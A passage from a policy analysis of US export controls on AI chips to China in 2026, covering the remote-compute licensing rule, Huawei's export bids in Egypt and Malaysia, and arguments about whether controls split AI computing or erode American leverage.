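or about 760 H100s. It takes only about 330 of Nvidia's faster B200s to reach the same total. At 35 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training, so a Chinese company can't do much frontier training below the limit.

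The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. A company might therefore try to rent 700 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. That would be of little use for a large training run, but it could work for inference because each site can hold its own copy of the model.

Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule. It is unclear how BIS will treat deals that operators made when renting was legal. Morrison Foerster calls several of the agency's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable".

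The rule also requires a licence for all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters report the transactions. So an American cloud company can keep building in Johor without a licence for each shipment, but it still needs one to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

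Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media videos or products for online shoppers, don't need the data-centre licence. BIS says they pose less of a security threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations. It could also be hard to police, because the same chips can be used to train language models.

Enforcement depends heavily on what exporters and operators know about their customers. BIS requires them to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which should make it harder for them to claim ignorance. But a customer can still deceive an honest supplier by using a shell company, as TSMC's experience with Huawei's dies suggests.

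### Effects in the first days

The rule was already affecting business by 25 November, when Kok and colleagues reported that bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The loan would buy about 12,000 B300s at Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 each. These would be equivalent to some 27,000 H100s, about 36 times the licence threshold. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips had also suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, according to the Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho.

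Chinese companies have so far mostly described what they expect to happen. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of the restrictions. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for data-centre expansion. Both companies have reason to prepare investors for bad news, but they gain little by exaggerating their dependence on foreign chips while Beijing is urging companies to buy local ones.

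The rule probably didn't cause the wait of more than a year for new Chinese chips. SMIC's factories were already almost full in the third quarter, and Chinese companies were scrambling for overseas capacity before BIS acted. But the rule is likely to lengthen the wait, as customers who lose access to rented chips look for replacements at home. Ho expects model development to slow noticeably in the coming months. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will cope best because they invested early in their own data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals.

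The size of the loss will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how strictly it enforces the February deadline. If Chinese firms lost all their remote capacity, about 1 million H100-equivalents, Huawei would need about 14 months at its 2026 pace to replace it. Beijing could make up more than half of the loss much sooner by letting the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, if there are in fact 600,000 of them. The American rule has therefore given Beijing more reason to relax its own import limits.

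## Whether AI computing has divided into two separate systems

By late 2026 Washington was limiting the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad, and Beijing was barring most US-licensed chips from the mainland. China now has its own range of AI chips, but it makes them with foreign tools and often foreign memory, and hardly anyone outside China seems to have bought them. This evidence from 2026 supports a weaker claim than the one Hugging Face made in October 2025, that "a parallel AI infrastructure is rapidly materializing" in China.

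### What counts as bifurcation

Bifurcation is the division of AI computing into two systems that do not depend on each other for tools, chips, software or customers. One way to test for it is to ask how much of its work each side could still do three years after all trade between them stopped. If both could do nearly all of it, the systems are separate.

Leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips, even though Nvidia's share of the AI cards shipped in China has dropped from about 95 percent to 34 percent. A fall in trade therefore doesn't show that AI computing has divided into two separate systems, because a customer that buys less may depend completely on what it still buys.

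Separate product lines don't amount to separate computing systems. Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for China alone, but TSMC made them alongside Nvidia's other chips and they ran the same CUDA software. Having many suppliers isn't enough either. If buyers anywhere could choose among Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei, and switch when prices changed, the world would have several supply chains, but its users would not be divided into two groups.

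Dependence can also be lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled both a disruption in Taiwan and a decoupling of the two economies. The ratio covers chip use across the whole economy. For AI chips in particular, the United States is also very exposed to a disruption in Taiwan, because Nvidia and AMD rely on TSMC.

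The industry can divide further at one layer than at another:

| Layer | A complete split would mean | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing tools | Chinese factories can keep running without foreign machines, parts or chemicals | Barely split |
| Chips | Neither side uses the other's processors, dies or memory | Partly split |
| Software | Developers cannot move a model to the other side's chips without rewriting it | Partly split |
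| Data centres | Chinese companies compute only on Chinese chips, and nobody else does | Partly split, and likely to go further in 2027 |
| Models | Each side's models run only on its own chips and serve only its own users | Barely split |
| Customers in third countries | Each country buys from one side only, and both sides have customers | Not split, because nearly all buy American |

### Tools and chips

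China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, down from more than a third in 2024. This drop is weak evidence that China has become independent of Dutch equipment, because Chinese chipmakers had already stockpiled machines and are still using the Dutch scanners they bought earlier. There are still too few Chinese immersion scanners to replace them.

An SMIC factory that uses Dutch machines to make Ascend chips only for Chinese data centres is a hard case for the definition. Whether it counts as part of a separate system depends on how long after an embargo it is assessed. After a week, the factory would probably be running normally. Its photoresist would be unusable within months, and after three years without spare parts it might be producing far less than before. By the three-year test, it is not part of a separate system. The Dutch supplier, ASML,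 would lose about a sixth of its sales but could sell some of those machines elsewhere.

China still depends on foreign AI chips and components more than other countries depend on Chinese ones. About 43 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 relies on foreign memory, and Nvidia was selling large numbers of processors in China at least until November. American developers use few if any Chinese AI chips, but they do rely on simpler Chinese components. China exported $177 billion worth of chips in the first half of 2026, 96 percent more than a year earlier (James 2026, *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*). The average exported chip was worth about a dollar, and rising memory prices inflated the total, so these figures are not evidence that China is exporting Huawei's Ascend AI chips. But the Chinese customs administration attributed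 the increase to worldwide demand for AI hardware, and if that is even partly right, data centres outside China contain many cheap Chinese chips.

The American rule of November 2026 will probably widen the split among chip designers. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, and it has left designers based in places where buying AI chips requires a licence with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make an advanced chip, even one for a permitted use, will find it harder to prove that the chip is not restricted and may have to wait for capacity at SMIC.

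### Software, data centres and models

CUDA and Huawei's CANN are separate platforms, but developers write most models in PyTorch, which works with both. Hugging Face describes several Chinese-led projects that go further, such as FlagGems from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which aims to replace Nvidia's libraries with code that doesn't depend on one make of chip. These projects do challenge CUDA, as Hugging Face says, but they also work against a split, because code that runs on any chip makes it easier for developers to move to Huawei and equally easy to move back. Code that ran well only on CANN would be better evidence of a split. DeepSeek took a small step in that direction in 2025, when it gave its V3.1 model a number format intended for the next generation of Chinese chips, but the model also runs on Nvidia hardware.

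The split will probably grow fastest in data centres, because the November rule threatens the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is about a third of their total. Even inside China, data centres use a mix of Chinese and foreign chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's median but well within ChinaTalk's range. China also has large data centres that use Huawei's chips. One that Huawei built at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

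How much further the split goes depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes US policy as divided between making deals with China and robustly enforcing the controls on chips and computing, with a middle course more likely than either. In that case, some Chinese companies would presumably keep renting American chips under licence.

Models move between the two systems most easily. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and by October 2025 developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions. According to Hugging Face, Martin Casado, a partner at the American investment firm a16z, said that a significant portion of US start-ups were building on Chinese open-weight models. US models reach China less, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. The popularity of Chinese models has brought in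 little money so far. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

Suppose a company in Frankfurt serves a Chinese open-weight model to German customers on Nvidia chips. Once the company has downloaded the weights, nobody in China can withdraw them. If trade stopped, the company would lose only future versions of the model, so it depends on China, but only weakly. Huawei earns nothing from this arrangement but could benefit later, because Chinese engineers now adapt the most popular models to Huawei's Ascend chips as soon as the models come out. With some work, a company already using such a model could move it to Ascend, which it could not do with a closed American model.

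### The 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

For the division to spread beyond China, foreign customers would have to start buying Chinese AI hardware. Washington tried to prevent this in May 2025 with guidance from BIS on Ascend chips, which relied on three steps:

1. Huawei and its manufacturers had probably used American software or equipment to design or make the chips.
2. The foreign direct product rule therefore required a licence, which they probably didn't have.
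3. US export law forbids anyone who knows about such a violation to buy, use, transport or service the goods.

BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Its first announcement said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a warning about the risk of a violation, which could still worry a bank or data-centre operator with American business. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the US measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company operating in both countries could therefore get into trouble either for buying the chips or for refusing them because of the guidance.

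The guidance has legal force because the systems have not split. If Huawei could make the same chips without American technology, the first step would fail and BIS would need another legal basis.

### Huawei's bids in Egypt and Malaysia

Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors in 2025 but completed no sales, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs.

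In 2026 it tried again with better hardware. Huawei offered the Egyptian government 1,408 of its new Ascend 950 chips for training and another 600 processors, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters. It promised to finish the work in 12 months. If all of the chips were 950s, the computing power would be

2,008 × 0.51 = 1,024 H100-equivalents,

or about as much as 450 of Nvidia's B300s. That would hardly matter to the world's supply of computing power, but it would have been the first known export of Huawei's most advanced Ascends, as Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, points out. The US State Department took it seriously enough to start assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

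China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi to expand cooperation on AI. After Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an American consortium, and the government soon announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). The announced cost looks too low for a full 200 megawatts. Even if Egypt spent all of it on chips, it could buy only 25,000 B300s at Epoch AI's assumed price, and those would use perhaps a quarter of the power, so the sum may cover only a first phase. But even if a tenth of the money went on chips, Egypt would get more than five times as much computing power as Huawei had offered.

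Competition between Chinese and American chips is closer in Malaysia. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but withdrew the statement a day later. In September 2026 the government was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under Malaysian control, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. Choosing them would make Malaysia's government the first foreign one known to have officially preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones. One person said the government regarded the decision as purely commercial. It had not announced a supplier as of 8 September, according to Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI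 cloud* (2026).

The chip under consideration was the 910C, because Huawei was making only limited numbers of the 950. This makes it harder to describe Malaysia as joining a Chinese system. A Malaysian operator would depend on Huawei for repairs, software and its next order, but the machines would probably still contain Korean memory and perhaps TSMC dies. Once the Korean memory ran out, Malaysia could not simply order more of the same chip.

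The head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business said in June that the company was also considering using its Ascend chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). But Stan knew of no confirmed Ascend export as of late August 2026, and Egypt's announcement ruled out the best candidate. Huawei may have made small private sales without announcing them.

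### Whether China has chips to spare

Huawei has made mixed statements about exports. In September, Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees that Ascend should be able to run every AI model, in China and beyond. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. But Eric Xu said the same month that Huawei had no plans for a broad expansion abroad, which fits better with the shortage of chips in China.

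Huawei could still export a few chips for show during a shortage. The Egyptian order would have taken about 0.13 percent of the Ascends that Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Malaysia's order could be much larger. At Huawei's average revenue of around $9,200 per card in 2025, the whole Malaysian budget would buy about 53,000 chips, or 12 percent of the 910Cs expected in 2026. The real number would be lower, since the budget also has to cover other equipment and the 910C probably costs more than the average card.

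Supplying a large share of the foreign market is another matter. According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else. If Nvidia's output in 2026 followed the same pattern, countries other than the United States and China would receive

0.18 × 23 million = 4.1 million H100-equivalents.

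Huawei's entire output, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is about a fifth of that, so Huawei could not take Nvidia's place abroad even if it exported every chip it made.

IFP cites this shortage to answer the argument that the United States should sell chips to China to hold back Huawei. It argues that production limits keep Chinese companies from meeting demand at home or abroad, and that Beijing would protect their market whatever the United States sold. The claim about protection looks right, given that Beijing has refused to admit most of the H200s. The claim about production may be slightly too strong, because more American chips in China would free some Ascends for export, and a few thousand chips are enough to win a government's contract in deals this small.

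### The American export programme

President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Groups of companies put together packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The department said in November 2026 that it had chosen the first 33 packages and that companies could apply from 30 November for support for specific deals with identified foreign demand, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). It is also setting up a centre to serve as the main gateway for such exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The State Department began a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials with American allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

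The packages only became available at the end of November, so it is too early for results. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme might just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A sale to a rich customer that had already chosen Nvidia would add to the programme's totals without changing where the world's AI hardware comes from. The government may have made more of a difference in Egypt, where the State Department was organising an offer to compete with an existing Chinese bid, but nobody outside the negotiations can say what Egypt would have done otherwise.

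Washington wants other countries to build on American technology, but its November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, except to American companies. Malaysia's government project would not qualify for that exemption, so its officials would have to go through American licensing to buy Nvidia chips. If they bought Ascends instead, they would face risk under American law. These obstacles could push Malaysia towards Huawei or make its government more careful to stay on good terms with Washington.

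### Does gatekeeping by one bloc have to split the world?

A common argument holds that a group of countries that controls access to AI computing will inevitably divide the world in two. It has three premises:

1. Excluding a country leads it to build a rival supply chain.
2. The rival's products become good enough for other countries to use.
3. Those countries then have to choose one side.

Hugging Face supports the first premise by calling the 2022 controls a "catalyst" for China's chip industry. The controls did bring Chinese chipmakers customers, but China's effort began years earlier and had large technology companies, a huge domestic market and a decade of subsidies behind it. Exclusion alone is not enough. The United States and its allies have also cut Russia off from advanced chips since 2022, and Russia has produced no competitive AI processor. The premise therefore holds for China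 and might hold for one or two other large economies, but it is not a general rule.

Whether China's rival system becomes good enough depends on the task. Huawei's systems can run leading Chinese models, which is probably most of what a government wants from a national cloud. Training is harder, and Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for it for at least the next few years, accepting the extra cost of Chinese chips only when they couldn't get anything better. A foreign developer with access to Nvidia has even less reason to accept that cost. Quantity is the larger obstacle for now, because other countries can't choose a chip that is unavailable, even if it is good enough.

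The third premise is the weakest. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have signed dozens of agreements with Chinese technology companies since 2018, according to a tracker that Lee cites. Many involve surveillance and smart-city systems, and the largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial-recognition company SenseTime. The United States nevertheless authorised exports of advanced AI chips to G42 in Abu Dhabi and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia in November 2025, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each. The two countries buy both Chinese applications and American computing power, and nothing about the technology prevents this.

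When countries have to choose, it is usually because a government has made them. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The guidance on Ascend chips works the same way, by making the Chinese option legally risky. Packages that bundle chips with models and applications could have a milder effect, because their buyers have less reason to look elsewhere for any part. A gatekeeper could refuse to sell its best chips to China and still allow other countries to use mixed systems.

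A country that chose one side could still switch later. Operators replace AI chips every few years, and a data centre that runs open-weight models through PyTorch could change suppliers at the next replacement. Malaysia might buy Ascends for its government cloud in 2027 and Nvidia chips in 2031, while American cloud companies kept operating in Johor. To lock a country in, a supplier would need software that works only on its own chips, or a government willing to punish customers who leave.

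## Whether a second supply chain weakens the controlling states' power

Domestic chips can strengthen China's bargaining position long before AI computing splits into two separate systems. A government threatened with losing foreign chips compares how it would fare with and without them, and even a slow domestic chip makes the loss less harmful.

### What a country loses by being cut off

Leverage is what a controlling state can obtain or prevent because the other side would lose by being cut off. The size of that loss depends on the other side's best alternative:

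leverage = value with access − value of the best alternative.

A government should refuse any demand that would hurt it more than being cut off would, so the harm a cutoff would do limits what the controlling state can get.

Suppose a country needs 100 units of computing power and imports whatever it can't make. In the simplest case, it gets one point for each unit it has. Alternatively, it might need the computing power for a single purpose, such as running one existing model for its military planners. It then gets 100 points if it has enough for that purpose and none otherwise.

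| Domestic supply | Loss if value is proportional | Loss if 20 units are enough | Loss if it takes 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Suppose a country wants 100 units of compute and its domestic production rises from zero to 50. If the value of compute is proportional to its quantity, the controlling state's leverage falls steadily, and half of it remains when production reaches 50. If 20 units are enough for the country's purpose, the first 20 remove all the leverage and the next 30 make no difference. If the purpose takes 60 units, the rise to 50 does not weaken the controlling state at all.

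Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips is far more than a government needs to run one model, but it would barely cover one frontier training run. The United States has therefore probably lost whatever leverage it had over China's small uses of compute, but kept much of its leverage over the large ones.

The need can also grow. If the country makes 20 of its 100 units, and in a year its need grows 4.2 times (like frontier training runs) while its own production grows 1.5 times (like Huawei's), it will make

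30 ÷ 420 = 7 percent

of what it needs. In the proportional case its loss from a cut-off has risen from 80 to 93 percent of the need, although it makes more chips than before. The purpose that takes 20 units is still safe. People who disagree about whether China is escaping American leverage are often thinking of different columns of the table.

A cut-off can't take back chips that China already has. Just over a third of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted at the end of 2025 was rented, and the controlling states could have switched off only that part at short notice. A buyer keeps an H200 for years, so selling chips gives up leverage that renting them out preserves.

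Some supporters of the controls want China to have less computing power whatever it offers in return, so they aren't seeking leverage in this sense. A state that has already refused to sell can no longer threaten to refuse, so it can bargain only by offering to allow sales. A second supply chain makes both denial and bargaining less effective, but evidence that one is failing isn't necessarily evidence about the other.

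### Hubs and the states that control them

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how ordinary business decisions can give a government this kind of power, which they call weaponized interdependence. Companies looking for efficiency connect to whichever supplier or service already has the most connections. A few of these become dominant hubs, and leaving one is hard unless many others leave at the same time. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it against others if it has the domestic institutions to give the hub orders. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

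Farrell and Newman distinguish a state's power to see what passes through a hub, the "panopticon effect", from its power to shut others out of the hub, the "chokepoint effect". Their two cases show that a state can have the first power without the second. With its allies, the United States could both get information from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments, and cut countries off from it. The United States could also collect information from the internet companies under its jurisdiction, but it had no institutions for making them exclude whole countries.

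TSMC and ASML resemble hubs, because designers and chipmakers from many countries depend on them, and American law reaches both companies through the technology they use. This gives the controlling states a different kind of power from that of a large market, or of a country that supplies a particular good another country depends on. If only Nvidia's sales to China were at stake, the case would be simple dependence between two countries.

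Farrell and Newman's theory suggests that a second supply chain should be hard to build, since individual companies can't easily leave an established network. A Chinese cloud company on its own would have had little reason to give up Nvidia. But Beijing can order many companies to leave together, which solves the coordination problem that normally protects a hub. Farrell and Newman also limit their argument to the short to medium term and accept that networks may change over a longer period.

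The theory also fits chips imperfectly because part of the supply chain doesn't depend on network effects. A payment system is useful because others use it, and CUDA benefits from its users in much the same way, but a lithography machine would work just as well if nobody else owned one. ASML's position rests mostly on know-how that is hard to copy. If China could learn to make the machines, it could replace ASML's without persuading anyone else to switch.

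### A model of coercion and defence

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, ask what other countries do when they expect a dominant country, or hegemon, to use its position. Their basic model is about financial services and makes these assumptions:

- There is one hegemon, and all the other countries are alike.
- Companies can use the hegemon's service or a domestic one, and each can partly replace the other.
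- The hegemon's service improves as more of the world uses it. A domestic service improves only with use at home.
- Foreign governments act first, by subsidising or restricting either service. The hegemon then demands money or political concessions.
- Companies comply as long as that costs them no more than losing access.
- Nobody but the hegemon can make threats.

The hegemon's power is the gap between what a company gets by complying and what it gets by refusing. If other governments don't respond, the hegemon draws their countries into its system more deeply than is efficient, because this makes their own services worse and increases what they lose by refusing. In the basic model, governments that anticipate this subsidise their domestic services and restrict the hegemon's as far as possible, until every country relies entirely on its own. Every country, including the hegemon, ends up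 worse off than if nobody had practised coercion or defended against it.

Beijing has used both instruments, subsidizing chipmakers through the Big Fund and banning purchases of Nvidia's chips. But the model's prediction that every country separates doesn't carry over, because it treats all countries other than the hegemon as identical, and hardly any besides China could attempt to make their own AI chips. The model's hegemon also wants payments and concessions, whereas Washington's stated aim is to limit what China can do with AI. The model's hegemon would care about such limits only if it could sell permission to exceed them.

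In the model, a hegemon can also gain power by binding itself to use less of it, for example through an international organisation, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives.

Clayton and colleagues find that power rises very steeply as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. They contrast controlling 95 percent of an input with controlling 85 percent. A standard property of the kind of production function they use shows why the difference is large. If a country loses a supplier that accounted for a share *s* of its spending on an input, its costs for that input multiply by

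(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)),

where ε measures how easily one source replaces another. With ε set at 3 as an example, losing a 95 percent supplier makes the input 4.5 times as expensive. Losing an 85 percent supplier makes it 2.6 times as expensive, and losing a 50 percent supplier only 1.4 times. The first small alternative is therefore worth far more than later additions of the same size.

By this reasoning, the controlling states' power over finished chips has already been through its steepest decline, since Chinese brands supply more than half of the cards sold in China. Foreign companies still control nearly all of the supply of immersion scanners, so a few dozen machines from Shanghai Aishengna could reduce the allies' leverage more than several hundred thousand extra Ascend chips would, provided SMIC could run them. SMIC would still need Japanese photoresist, though, and domestic scanners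 would help only while it had that and every other input it needs.

### The erosion argument

Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the view that export controls destroy the power they rely on. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang argued that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Each step of the argument runs into an objection:

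1. *Customers who can't buy Nvidia's chips pay Huawei instead.* Many did, and Huawei's revenue from AI chips is growing quickly. But Huawei already sells everything it can make, so more customers mostly let it charge more.
2. *Huawei spends the money on better chips.* Money and demanding users do improve designs and software. They can't buy an EUV machine, and they have bought only limited amounts of high-bandwidth memory.
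3. *Better Chinese chips reduce what China would lose by being cut off.* This is true for uses where those chips are good enough, which include much inference. It is much less true for the largest training runs, and the factories themselves still depend on foreign tools.
4. *China would have stayed dependent if the United States had kept selling.* Beijing was working towards self-sufficiency years before the AI chip controls, and has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved.

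The argument depends on its fourth step, which is the weakest. If Beijing would have replaced Nvidia anyway, the controls may have hastened the loss of power but didn't cause it. The first three steps are stronger for software than for hardware, because developers who adapt their models to Ascend reduce Nvidia's advantage without needing more wafers.

Huang also compares AI with 5G, saying that the United States must not repeat its mistake there and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". The comparison is weak evidence about the effects of export controls, because Huawei became the leading maker of mobile network equipment before Washington stopped it from buying American components and having its chips made at TSMC. Huawei's rise shows that a Chinese company can overtake its Western rivals when it has full access to their technology, which is close to what supporters of the controls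 fear.

Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends, as *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, 2026) observes. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers who questioned Huang on 1 December said he had credibility problems. The hearings were mainly about suspected chip smuggling. Two days later, Huang's written statement to a Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), left out the argument about Huawei. It kept the broader principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and added that America should get the most advanced chips first.

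Others without Nvidia's commercial interest make the same argument. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller, an academic who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that the United States is building the rival it fears. Mueller adds that chokepoints on computing can't work without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy into the controls". The rules have in fact spread from chips to memory, packaging and rented computing, which shows that each version had gaps, though a rule that closes a gap may still work.

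Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* that Huawei's Eric Xu has also credited the American restrictions with making China's chip supply chain grow. Xu knows the industry from the inside, but Huawei would benefit if Washington believed its controls were useless.

### The hardening argument

Chris McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from many of the same facts, and his argument matches the growing-need version of the toy example. He argues that being cut off from American chips hurts China more over time, even as its own production rises, because AI needs more computing power every year and Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's.

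McGuire also uses cloud companies' spending to show how the gap reinforces itself. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire says this is because Chinese companies can't get enough chips to fill more data centres. Companies with fewer data centres will presumably earn less from AI and have less to invest later, but this is harder to prove because Chinese companies may also be spending less for other reasons.

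The objection to this first part is that a growing gap matters if the United States wants to keep its lead in frontier models, but not if it fears a particular use for which China already has enough computing power. Huawei's new schedule would also roughly halve the per-chip lead that McGuire expected Nvidia to have in 2027.

McGuire attributes the gap to the controls on chipmaking equipment. The Ascend 950 has less rated computing power than the 910C, which McGuire treats as a sign of Huawei's difficulties. Epoch AI gives a less dramatic explanation, that smaller dies give SMIC far better yields. In both explanations, the problem stems from SMIC's lack of EUV machines. But some of the gap would exist without any controls, because Nvidia and TSMC were ahead before 2022 and have kept improving.

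If control over chips weakens, the controlling states can rely more on control over memory and chipmaking tools. This part of the hardening argument is strong, since China has found it much easier to design a processor than to replace an immersion lithography scanner. Washington seems to be moving toward such controls. In late November 2026 it was considering further restrictions on chipmaking equipment and AI memory, according to AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

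Shifting controls from chips to the supplies used to make them has drawbacks that McGuire's comparison of chips doesn't capture. The United States can stop Nvidia's exports by itself, but it needs Dutch, Japanese and South Korean cooperation to control the supplies used to make Huawei's chips. The erosion argument also applies to chipmaking equipment, because a Chinese chipmaker that expects to lose access to ASML's machines has a strong reason to help a local toolmaker fix its own. If China could eventually make its own scanners, mirrors and photoresist, the allies would have little left to control.

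Even commentators in China's state press accept part of McGuire's case. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a Global Times article, Tao (2026) quotes the telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time". Xiang blamed the high cost of large training clusters and named advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck, but thought China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap. Ma Jihua, another analyst Tao interviewed, expected that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to domestic chips for inference. Their comments suggest that China is becoming less dependent on foreign chips for inference but still depends on them for training.

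### Selling weaker chips to keep China dependent

The US allowed sales of the H20, and later the H200, to give China chips that were good enough to keep its companies using CUDA and buying less from Huawei, but not good enough to let it catch up. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology.

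Whether the policy makes sense depends on whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. In the earlier example of a country that needs 100 units, suppose its industry would grow from 20 units to 50 without imports. If sales of 40 units stop that growth, the country has 60 units instead of 50, and the seller can threaten to withhold 40. That leverage may be worth letting the country have ten extra units. But if the industry grows to 50 anyway, the country ends up with 90, and the seller has supplied 40 extra units for the same leverage.

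China in 2026 looks much more like the second case. Memory supply and chip yields limit Huawei's production, so an extra H200 doesn't prevent an Ascend from being made or sold. The argument for the policy is stronger in software, because engineers who can get Nvidia's chips spend less time improving CANN. But that benefit comes slowly, and it is hard to weigh against the computing power China would get immediately. McGuire calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have used about 9 percent of Nvidia's output and given China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

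American opponents of the policy object to that gain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", according to EconoTimes. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Mueller accuses leading AI companies of wanting protection from competition. But members of both parties in Congress also oppose the policy. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying on 3 December that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

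Beijing had its own reasons to refuse. A customer who hears that the seller wants it addicted can expect the seller to exploit that dependence later, and Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that governments will restrict a service to avoid this. Chinese officials had also seen Washington stop and restart H20 sales within a few months. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied.

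In December 2025, McGuire called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Later events only partly fit this reading, because China gained access to a better chip, the H200, but then kept most of those out too. Beijing may have been holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But its instruction to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for inference suggests that it wants to depend on foreign chips only where domestic ones aren't yet good enough.

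In principle, Washington could make its chips more attractive by promising not to cut them off, as the self-restrained hegemon does in Clayton and colleagues' model. But such a promise would be hard to believe, because one administration can undo another's policy and Congress can overrule both. A binding promise would also be unacceptable to anyone who wants to be able to stop sales if China misuses the chips. After the events of November 2026, the middle policy has few defenders left in either capital. It may not have been abandoned entirely, since White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that sales of the next generation of chips would face more rigorous procedures, according to Tao, and did not rule them out.

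### American satellites after 1999

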